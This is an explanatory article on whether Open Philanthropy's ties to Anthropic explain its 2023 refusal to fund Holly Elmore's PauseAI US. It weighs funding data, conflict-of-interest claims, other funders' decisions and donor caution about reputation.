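# The dispute between Holly Elmore and Open Philanthropy over funding public advocacy for an AI pause

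## The two sides, the money and the refusal

Holly Elmore is an American activist who runs PauseAI US, a small organisation that holds protests and lobbies Congress for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on the dangers of AI. Elmore says Open Philanthropy turned her away in 2023 because it is too close to AI companies, above all Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Other advocates, including people at the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, have made similar complaints about funders in the effective altruism (EA) movement, which Open Philanthropy is part of. EA tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and much of the money and many of the staff in AI safety come from it. Elmore came from it too, though she no longer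 counts herself a member.

### The pause and the groups that campaign for it

The PauseAI groups use "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. They want governments to set it by international treaty, since a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind. PauseAI US (2024) argued in a November appeal to donors that nobody understands powerful AI well enough to build it safely, so everybody should wait until somebody does. Felix De Simone, the organisation's lobbyist, tells congressional offices that governments could enforce such a treaty by tracking chips, detecting large training runs and requiring chips to report how their owners use them. He cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements as a precedent.

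PauseAI US wants the treaty, but it expects most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that are politically acceptable to propose, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. Its donors are therefore mostly paying for a shift in opinion, which is harder to measure than the passage of a law.

Elmore is an evolutionary biologist by training. She organised EA activities at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The response convinced Elmore that the public would accept a moratorium, and she left her job to argue for one. On Manifund (2023), a website where donors fund charitable projects, she argued that animal welfare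 campaigners who negotiate with food companies over cage sizes do better because groups such as PETA publicly make the strongest demand. She wrote that AI safety had plenty of people playing this "inside game" of access and expertise, but almost nobody playing the "outside game" of public pressure.

In *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, an early crowdfunding appeal, Elmore proposed letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators, with demonstrations to follow once she had volunteers. By November 2024, PauseAI US was planning quarterly protests and monthly leafleting, and De Simone had met with 16 congressional offices since August.

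PauseAI Global is a separate organisation, which Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. According to PauseAI's website, its legal body is a Dutch foundation dating from February 2024. It now works as a federation of more than fifteen national groups. PauseAI US told a prospective donor that it keeps a separate legal identity largely because it lobbies and must follow American lobbying law. In the same reply, Elmore called the two groups complementary but argued that hers would make better use of an extra dollar, pointing out that it had three full-time employees while PauseAI Global then had none.

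The shared name causes trouble for both PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. When PauseAI Global asked for money in 2026 and noted that PauseAI US was a separate organization, one reader replied that nothing short of a new name would keep their reputations separate. A third group, Stop AI, adds to the confusion. Elmore says she expelled its founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts.

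### How Open Philanthropy pays for things

Open Philanthropy's staff look for promising projects and recommend grants, but the money comes from donors. Most of it comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Just over $200 million of that came from other donors, so Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

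Open Philanthropy has funded advocacy before. In the same letter, it says it made early grants to the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more house-building in American cities, when the cause had almost no organisers. It also takes credit for the corporate commitments that its farm animal grantees have won. A general distaste for campaigning therefore cannot explain a refusal to fund protests about AI, although lobbying for housing differs from picketing an AI company.

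Under American tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity can offer donors a deduction but may do only a limited amount of lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit but its donors get no deduction. Elmore set out to create one of each. In July 2023 she worried that Manifund might be unable to support her proposal because it involved political advocacy, and she later told donors that many common sources of charitable money exclude political organisations like hers.

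### Who has paid for PauseAI US

The first money came from individuals. Elmore recalled in late 2024 that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had let her quit her job. The donors were connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme, also supported her as an individual.

PauseAI US then depended on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. SFF gave it several speculation grants, which are quick awards made ahead of a funding round, but nothing in the main round of 2024. The decision surprised Elmore and left the organisation with only enough money to last until the end of the year. She appealed for $150,000 to keep it running until the middle of 2025.

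That appeal raised $100,000 through Manifund. A single donor gave $90,000 of it as one bitcoin, and eleven other gifts made up the rest. The large donor expressed disappointment that the big AI safety funders still concentrated on technical research. For comparison, Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, a fact page that draws on the group's tax return, puts the group's 2024 revenue at $288,319.

PauseAI US did receive institutional funding. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness and building community engagement. FLI published the entry on 12 May 2026 and gave no year for the grant, but Elmore was already naming FLI among her funders around the end of 2025, so the grant may well be older.

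| Date | Payer | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Individual donors | About $400 to $10,000 each | To Elmore personally, before PauseAI US existed as a legal entity |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | Not public | To Elmore personally |
| 2024 | SFF, speculation grants | Not public | Several awards |
| 2024 | SFF, main round | Nothing | Left PauseAI US with money only to the end of the year |
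| November 2024 | One donor, through Manifund | $90,000 | One bitcoin |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Eleven other gifts through Manifund | $10,000 in all | Completed the $100,000 |
| By the end of 2025 | SFF | Not public | Elmore names SFF as a funder, which may mean a new grant or only the awards of 2024 |
| Year uncertain, listed May 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 | Public awareness and community engagement |

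For 2026 Elmore projected a budget of $440,000 and set out to raise $1 million, partly as a reserve and partly to hire beyond a staff of three. She rejects the idea that PauseAI US is bad at raising money, saying it has a wider spread of donors than most EA charities that depend on one or two large funds. She has a fair point about independence, but in late 2024 she told readers of the EA Forum that the group had no big funders, and nine-tenths of the money from that season's appeal had come from one person's bitcoin.

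### PauseAI Global's money

The international federation has had even less money for its size. In about June 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the federation had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. They estimated that it would need $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to build a much larger movement. However, Longterm Wiki reports that the Dutch foundation counted €715,000 in donations up to December 2025, which exceeds the $600,000 total at any recent exchange rate. The difference might be unspent donations, but neither source explains it.

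The funding shortage affected the national groups first. PauseAI Global had been paying all of the British group's costs, about £100,000 a year. Miller wrote on the British group's behalf that this support would stop at the end of June 2026 and that the group had not secured any money to replace it.

Fournes, the federation's chief executive, said after the appeal that a significant donation should keep the federation funded for two months beyond October, to about December 2026. If the money ran out, he said, it would go back to relying on volunteers. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that the French group had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The march is weak evidence about the federation's finances, because the French group has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll.

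Money was still short across the field in late November. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and wanted new money to reach them within weeks, not months. Gates founded a grassroots group and wrote the article to appeal for funds, so Gates has some of the same interest as groups that appeal for their own funding.

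### The sums side by side

Coefficient Giving's letter gives no total for AI, but it reports $157 million in more than 200 grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. That is up to 16 per cent of the year's giving. The full AI share must be higher, since the organisation also funds AI governance work and programmes that train people to enter the field.

The average technical grant was somewhat under $800,000, more than PauseAI US planned to spend in all of 2026. Some grants are far larger. Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, lists on its *Support us* page $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about fifty times PauseAI US's budget for that year.

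Differences this large make lack of money an implausible reason for leaving pause advocacy out. Lack of staff time is more plausible, since the letter describes grantmakers' time as scarce and says that new grantees take far more labour per dollar at the start than established ones. But a funder that makes hundreds of grants a year could find the hours for one more if it wanted to, so the lack of time does not explain its unwillingness.

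### What happened in 2023

The public knows of the refusal through Elmore. She says Open Philanthropy gave her reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She found the reasons nonsensical and now believes they were a cover for Anthropic's interests. In an earlier statement, in late 2024, she wrote that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons". She doesn't name the person she dealt with, mention a sum or an application, or quote a letter or an email in either statement.

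So it is quite possible that she never applied formally. The timing fits, because in 2023 she was working as an individual, and she has written that she could begin seeking foundation grants only after Manifund became her fiscal sponsor, which let her project use its charitable status. The exchange sounds more like a conversation about whether Open Philanthropy would support pause advocacy at all than the rejection of a particular proposal.

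The refusal would still be real. Lightspeed was able to support her as an individual, and a large funder that rules out a whole line of work has little need to send rejection letters. But others can check less of what happened, because a formal application would normally leave a budget, a date and perhaps a written reason, while a conversation may leave only two people's memories of it.

None of the money that Elmore has described since then came from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. It is less certain whether either has funded protests or pause advocacy elsewhere. Open Philanthropy did support FLI, which published the 2023 letter. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four general grants between 2017 and 2020, totaling $626,000. All four came years before FLI called for a pause, so they don't show how the funder regards a pause.

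## The advocates' case that ties to AI companies explain the refusal

Elmore's explanation for the refusal has become much more serious over time. In November 2024, she attributed it to "political reasons" in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, without elaborating. The phrase could mean that Open Philanthropy avoids political work, or that it had allies it didn't want to upset. She also listed independence from both the AI companies and Open Philanthropy among her group's strengths, so she already saw the two as connected. That same month, she told EA Forum readers that the people who choose SFF's grants might be more biased towards industry than they realised.

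In June 2025, Elmore posted about a "courage problem" in EA in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), a thread she has kept adding to. In the replies, she complained that people had denied her grant applications because protests weren't to their taste. She didn't name a funder, and distaste for protest is a different motive from loyalty to a company.

In an EA Forum post around the turn of 2026, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy had lied to her in 2023 and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea. She said it did this because "they serve Anthropic's interests", and added in a reply to a reader that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win.

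She gave her fullest account around June 2026 to Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, on his podcast *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said she had approached Open Philanthropy by starting a conversation about a new cause, as she had done for others while at Rethink Priorities. Its staff were "very cagey" and gave her an objection that she later decided was untrue. She found this odd because Open Philanthropy would pay for brief investigations of all sorts of causes, some of them bizarre. She then looked back at its AI safety work, saw that it had gone into recruiting people for technical research, and concluded that it was helping Anthropic.

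So her charge of lying is a later inference, based partly on events after the conversation. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Joe Carlsmith, another prominent member of its staff, announced the same move that November. It's reasonable for Elmore to reread the conversation in light of later events, but she has never said publicly what the objection was, so nobody else can judge whether it was nonsense, let alone whether the person who raised it believed it.

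She offers one piece of more direct evidence, telling Shapira she had learned that people at Open Philanthropy privately call Anthropic "our player." If a named person confirmed this, it would be the best support for her accusation. But it is hearsay from an unnamed source, and it isn't clear who used the phrase, when, or whether they meant that Open Philanthropy should protect the company.

### The conflict of interest

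Elmore makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the people who controlled Open Philanthropy's money had an interest in Anthropic's success and acted on it. The second is that access to AI companies and the hope of a job at one determine what EA culture considers respectable, so even a grantmaker with no stake in any company would avoid protests.

The conflict-of-interest claim doesn't depend on anyone having lied. A judge steps down from a case about a relative's company because nobody, including the judge, can tell how much the relationship would affect the verdict. On this view, Open Philanthropy should not have been the one to decide whether the world needed a campaign to stop Anthropic's main activity, however sincere its staff were.

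In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. At the time, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela, who is now married to Karnofsky, is its president.

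Elmore told Shapira that Open Philanthropy had two seats on OpenAI's board, held by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Its grant to OpenAI came with only one seat, which Karnofsky took and gave up in 2021. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, but that is a weaker tie than a seat the funder controls.

Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. Elmore put his contribution at $500 million or $700 million, which can't be right because the whole round raised $124 million from several investors. She may have been thinking of the stake's later value. Press reports in late 2025 said that Moskovitz had moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. The transfer removed most of his personal financial interest, but it came two years after the refusal. Any charity that draws on those shares still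 has more to spend if Anthropic grows, and Shapira put the company's value at more than a trillion dollars by mid-2026.

Karnofsky's position in 2023 is less clear. He took leave from running Open Philanthropy that year and returned as its director of AI strategy, so he probably still influenced its thinking on AI. Elmore hasn't said whether he had any part in her conversation.

Carlsmith's move to Anthropic attracted the most public attention. In a long essay explaining it, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore replied on X with one word, "Sellout", and called the essay "grade A cope". Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry” in FOOM Magazine* reproduces the reaction of Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for the magazine. Rorvig had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until her reply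 made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. Elmore later told Shapira that she couldn't stand how people had congratulated Carlsmith for listing all the reasons against the move and then making it anyway.

The Carlsmith episode is weak evidence about the refusal. It happened two years later, and nobody has suggested that he handled Elmore's request. It shows that a thoughtful person at Open Philanthropy could think Anthropic's work might end in catastrophe and still want to work there, which has more to do with the culture than with anyone's shares.

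It's also hard to believe that anyone turned Elmore down to protect the value of an investment. In 2023 she was one person with a few small donations and posed no visible threat to it. Friendship and shared beliefs are more plausible motives. People who trusted the Amodeis and thought the world was better off with Anthropic at the frontier would have found a campaign to stop all the leading companies misguided, whether or not they owned any shares.

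### Jobs, access and respectability

Elmore's claim about culture is easier to support because it doesn't depend on what one person told her in 2023, and because she had worked for an organisation that relied on Open Philanthropy's money. She writes in *You can just leave EA* that Open Philanthropy dictated what some think tanks researched and whether they could share it, and gives Rethink Priorities as her example. She says that worrying about what the funder wanted affected how clearly she could think.

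Elmore sees jobs as the link between this dependence and the AI companies. She has called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She accepts that in theory plenty of useful technical work exists elsewhere, but says that in practice the people EA trains end up at the companies.

Coefficient Giving's account of its successes partly supports her argument. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, on MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy first funded in 2019 with $250,000. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He presents this as one of the organisation's best results, but Elmore would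 call much of it recruitment for AI companies.

She can take the theory too far, though. When Ben Goldhaber left an AI safety organisation to join Coefficient Giving, she asked on X whether this was the funder's latest attempt to gather talent for Anthropic. Staff moves can't do much to test the theory if it is supported both when people leave the funder for Anthropic and when they leave a safety group for the funder.

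Some people with industry experience agree with her about the pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, replied to her June 2025 post that he had struggled with courage himself, especially while he was there. He thought money, status and peer pressure affected even people who believed they were immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the companies when he thinks it improves safety, said the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause.

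The prospect of future donations adds to the pressure. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, and many people in EA hope that some of the money will reach causes they care about. Even a charity with no current link to Anthropic might therefore prefer not to offend it. EA and Anthropic also share some leaders. In 2025 Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

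However, the idea of a pause isn't generally taboo. A reader of *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* cited a survey that asked EA Forum users about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Of those surveyed, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI development in a safe American lab.

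These figures don't refute Elmore, because her complaint is about a core of people who work in the field and control the money, not about most forum users. She thinks the resistance to a pause comes from that core, and that younger and less involved members like the idea. Only a survey of the grantmakers could test her claim.

### Other people's complaints

Greg Colbourn, who gave PauseAI US the bitcoin worth $90,000, blamed company shares more directly than Elmore did at first. Hazell, who had spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, argued in March 2026 that the field was missing good opportunities because it had too few grantmakers. Colbourn replied that the whole sector was neglecting work on a pause because its mission had been corrupted "by Anthropic shareholding". He hoped Moskovitz would recognize this and act on it. His comment gives no new evidence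 about any particular decision.

Hazell does describe one way a donor's views could decide what gets funded without any grantmaker having a conflict of interest. He says donors sometimes have "firm preferences" against things their grantmakers would like to support. He rarely found this a problem himself but knew others who had. He doesn't say what the preferences were about, so his remark would fit a donor who wanted to protect Anthropic just as well as one who disliked protests.

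The Center for AI Policy provides a more detailed case. It lobbied Congress from June 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. Green-Lowe, its executive director, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, when the Center averaged about six full-time staff. Its model bill would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block a system's release if the office wasn't satisfied with the audit. Green-Lowe said explicitly that the Center wanted the government to be able to order a pause but was not advocating one.

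That makes it an imperfect comparison with PauseAI US. But a law that let officials block a release would restrict Anthropic far more directly than a protest outside its office. If funders turned Elmore away because of ties to Anthropic, they should have been wary of the Center too.

Green-Lowe instead argues that researchers fund research because they understand and like it. In mid-2025 he reviewed the professional backgrounds of staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, SFF, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. He found only one person with definite expertise in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15 per cent of an expert each, which brought the total to five. A similar method gave the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, or nearly four for every advocate. He had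 earlier estimated that American AI governance as a whole employed three researchers for every advocate.

His categories are rough. He counted recent graduates as researchers, and he left out SFF's anonymous advisers because he couldn't look them up. But he found only one clear expert, and different choices would hardly have produced a majority. A better objection is that Open Philanthropy already knew how to judge campaigns, because it had funded them for years in housing and farm animal welfare. Its AI staff could have asked colleagues for help, so a lack of expertise could explain their caution about advocacy but not a settled refusal to consider a pause.

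Green-Lowe sent his draft to all five funders a week before he published it. Several corrected factual errors and misunderstandings, but he says none gave him a satisfactory answer to the main criticism. One grant manager warned that complaining in public could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund the Center, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy expert by June.

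The Center also had problems of its own. Its co-founder Thomas Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after it started, and a former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong roles. Green-Lowe thinks funders gave Larsen's departure too much weight, though they told him only that other opportunities seemed more valuable.

He also described how one of the funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, handles conflicts of interest. A manager there had written that staff always step aside from decisions about romantic partners, and very probably from those about employers or housemates. Rules like these cover a grantmaker's ties to the applicant. A funder could follow them fully without considering Elmore's complaint, which is about ties to the company that the applicant wants to stop.

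### Who paid and who refused

To show that ties to AI companies explain the refusal, Elmore needs to show that someone with such ties influenced the answer she received, and that the answer would otherwise have been different. She has no public evidence of either. Other funders' decisions offer an indirect test. If her explanation is right, funders with ties to AI companies should tend to refuse, and funders without them should be more willing to pay.

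| Funder | Link to an AI company | PauseAI US | Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and Karnofsky's marriage | Refused to explore a pause in 2023, by Elmore's account | Declined |
| SFF | Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic | Several speculation grants, nothing in the main round of 2024 | Supported it |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn is a co-founder | $200,000 | Not public |
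| Macroscopic Ventures | Early investor in Anthropic | Not public | Declined |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | No known stake | Not public | Declined |
| Scott Alexander, a blogger who funds projects | No known stake | Not public | Declined |

Tallinn is the hardest case for the theory to explain. He led the Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, so his stake in the company is at least as great a conflict of interest. Yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and money from SFF kept PauseAI US going. The institute he helped found has also funded the group.

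SFF is an imperfect comparison because Tallinn generally doesn't vote on its grants. Elmore said in 2024 that he stays out because of his investments, though someone familiar with the process replied that his reasons were mostly unrelated. SFF's grants show that an Anthropic investor's money can reach a pause group when other people choose the recipients, but not what happens when the investor's own preferences count, as they may at Open Philanthropy.

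MIRI poses a different problem for the advocates' case. It wants an international treaty against building superintelligence, a position close to that of PauseAI US, yet it declined to fund the Center for AI Policy. MIRI is a charity with its own expenses, and both it and Alexander may have had better uses for their money. But their decisions show that a funder could turn down an advocacy group without having any company to protect.

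The table covers few funders, and several of them probably know one another's opinions, so it can't settle the matter. But it is evidence against the claims that owning part of Anthropic is enough to make a funder refuse and that funders refuse only when they have such a tie. Open Philanthropy did have a conflict of interest, which may have influenced its answer to Elmore, but the evidence that it decided the answer is weak. Shared beliefs and careers seem more likely to have mattered.

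Open Philanthropy's other grants help narrow down what it was unwilling to fund. It gave large sums to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, including money for its arm that can lobby without limit. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), by the donor Michael Dickens, ranks PauseAI US among the best places to give, but Dickens told a reader that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing existential risk. In the same discussion, a member of the funder's staff said it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to policymakers. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has also complained, in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, of misconceptions about what its team funds. However, Dickens was judging from outside, and Elmore had actually asked about a pause.

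A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic could still have paid for regulation the company could accept, so these grants don't rule out that motive. Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for AI Safety doesn't rule it out either. The Center received about $5.2 million in general support in 2022 and about $4 million more in 2023. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, so Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a group that raised the alarm in public in the same year that it turned Elmore away. But Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies signed that warning, and funding the Center did not mean opposing Anthropic.

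## The funders' reasons and those given by their defenders

Luke Muehlhauser's complaint about misconceptions was part of a longer statement in late 2024 about how Open Philanthropy chose its AI grants. He was answering critics in general and didn't mention PauseAI, so his statement bears on Elmore's case only indirectly.

He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities, and that outsiders could not tell from a rejection why it was made. He said most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often his team thought a project was good but that someone else should fund it, or the team had other priorities that quarter. This is a reasonable warning against inferring a motive from a single rejection, but Elmore says the funder set aside the whole subject.

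Another reason Muehlhauser gave was that some organisations may prefer money from funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. This comes close to conceding part of Elmore's argument. A campaign against Anthropic would be an obvious example, though he didn't give it. Open Philanthropy could have thought such a campaign worthwhile but believed that its own money would compromise the campaign. It could then have referred Elmore to another funder. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. Nothing in Elmore's account suggests that anyone offered her an introduction.

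Muehlhauser said that the AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised them too rarely. He also said that groups it supported regularly argued for policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. When some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised the companies much, he posted examples a colleague had collected, and one reader asked whether a journalist on the list had ever received Open Philanthropy's money. If his description is right, it counts against Elmore's charge that the organisation serves Anthropic, although a company can oppose a regulation and still fear a halt more.

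His account of where the money went explains a refusal more directly. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so it had spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research. It had spent less on advocacy for particular measures, of which a pause is one. Elmore agrees with much of this account of what Open Philanthropy did but disagrees about its reasons, because she sees the same spending as a recruitment programme for Anthropic.

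### What an employee said about the protests

An Open Philanthropy employee did discuss Elmore by name in December 2023, much closer to the refusal. The employee had written a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, about the European Union's agreement on its AI Act. A reader noticed that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to fund some of the best-known AI campaigners and asked what the employee thought of several of them, including Elmore. The employee replied but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

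The employee was "not sure what to think" about her work. It seemed good to hand out copies of a research paper to Meta's staff at a protest over open-source AI, and to make the public aware that AI could be catastrophic. Calling specifically for a pause seemed more complicated, because its merits depended on which policy people meant by "pause" and it might put off the experts whom policymakers trust. The employee also worried that such activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

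These are ordinary reservations, and someone could hold them without caring how well Anthropic does. But the employee may not have taken part in Elmore's conversation.

Some of the employee's other remarks were in line with Elmore's strategy. The employee praised the Future of Life Institute for steps such as its pause letter, which had started a public conversation in Europe and made another group's quieter talks with policymakers more productive. This is close to Elmore's argument about the inside and outside games. The employee also wanted people with a strong record in animal campaigns, which Elmore had taken as her model, to try similar techniques on AI policy.

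Yet a staff member's approval didn't guarantee a grant. In the same comment, the employee said the Center for AI Policy was doing good work so far, but Open Philanthropy later declined to fund it. The employee explained that Open Philanthropy should fund only some of the advocacy worth being excited about, partly because a grant had to meet a higher standard. In an earlier reply, the employee had called Open Philanthropy's strategy "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but said the organisation had taken a while to hire people who understood the opportunities. That delay supports Green-Lowe's complaint about a lack of political expertise, at least for 2023.

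By then Open Philanthropy had paid for AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. The employee said it chose them because they had a record of explaining policy ideas to key audiences and understood the technical problems. The Horizon fellowship, another grantee, places fellows in congressional offices of both parties. These grants all supported the inside game, as did the large ones to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

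### How a donor's caution reaches applicants

A donor who dislikes controversy can keep protests from getting money without forbidding them. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

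Moskovitz answered critics of the decision at length on the EA Forum. He objected when people reduced it to public relations, saying his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. But being blamed for other people's actions was plainly one of his reasons. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city reviled Moskovitz for the connection. A clarification had helped only a little.

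Someone suggested that Moskovitz give the money to an independent body and let it choose the grants. He replied that he had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the distinction. He felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, no matter how many people stood between him and the final decision.

This could easily count against protests, though the announcement doesn't mention them. A funder can't choose a protest group's volunteers or control what they shout outside an office. If one of them said something ugly, a newspaper could describe the incident as the work of a billionaire's activists.

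A grantmaker who liked Elmore's idea would therefore have had several people to persuade. Hazell says a large part of his job was making the case for grants to senior colleagues who didn't have time to investigate them. A grant that seemed obviously good to someone who had spent months on the subject might not seem so to the chief executive. Moskovitz would also have needed persuading, and he wrote that he couldn't know all the grantees and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. After the 2024 announcement, Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. Elmore's work could therefore have gone unfunded without anyone telling her it was off limits, because a sensible employee might have chosen to work on a grant that was easier to justify.

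The shortage of grantmakers that Hazell complained of in March 2026 makes this worse. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did the equivalent of full-time work investigating AI safety grants, and at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or left waiting. The organisation had recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects themselves. That may help people whose work the staff already find promising, but it probably makes funding harder to get for outsiders with unfamiliar plans.

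His account also offers an innocent explanation for the caginess Elmore remembers. He writes that grantmakers have to be careful about what they say because applicants can give a badly worded email more weight than its author intended. Staff who couldn't promise money, or weren't sure what their donor would accept, might well sound evasive.

In one confirmed case, the donor's preferences limited Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. Muehlhauser had written that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy projects to several funders. After a reader noticed that he hadn't said Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy and said other donors had money available. In October 2025, an update to the original announcement said Good Ventures would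 consider a wider range of right-of-centre work, case by case.

This restriction had no apparent connection to Anthropic. It is good evidence that a donor's preferences could shape which advocates got funded. It also weakens any defence of Open Philanthropy that relies on what Muehlhauser left out. His first statement hadn't mentioned this restriction, so it could also have omitted a similar one on protests.

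Moskovitz had reason to expect political attacks. He told EA Forum readers that he felt anxious about possible retribution for his work in national politics, where he is a major donor to Democrats. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. The gap has many possible causes and does not prove his accusation. But he made it even though Open Philanthropy mostly paid for research and training, and paying for street protests would have made it more believable.

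That attack came two years after Elmore's conversation. But in December 2023 the employee on LessWrong was already saying that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the organisation could be without harming its partners' work. So there was political caution at Open Philanthropy by the end of the year it turned her away.

### Habryka's explanation

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He thinks this concern for reputation explains more of what goes unfunded than conflicts of interest do. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be good and its risk obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures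 to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they read at the end.

Habryka had made a broader version of this argument on LessWrong in 2024, calling it speculative but saying he was confident of the general trend. He listed organisations that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, including MIRI and his own. He thought applicants could succeed only if they would never say anything strange or controversial in public. He said nobody would tell them this, because announcing the rule would itself cause a scandal, and that they would instead get less money until they understood.

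His comments on Anthropic partly support Elmore's case. He thought a grantee could safely mix criticism of the company with praise, but that telling the company it was harmful or should stop, as a pause campaign does, would be badly received. However, he also thought Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about criticism of AI companies, and that its worry about reputation did more damage in other areas.

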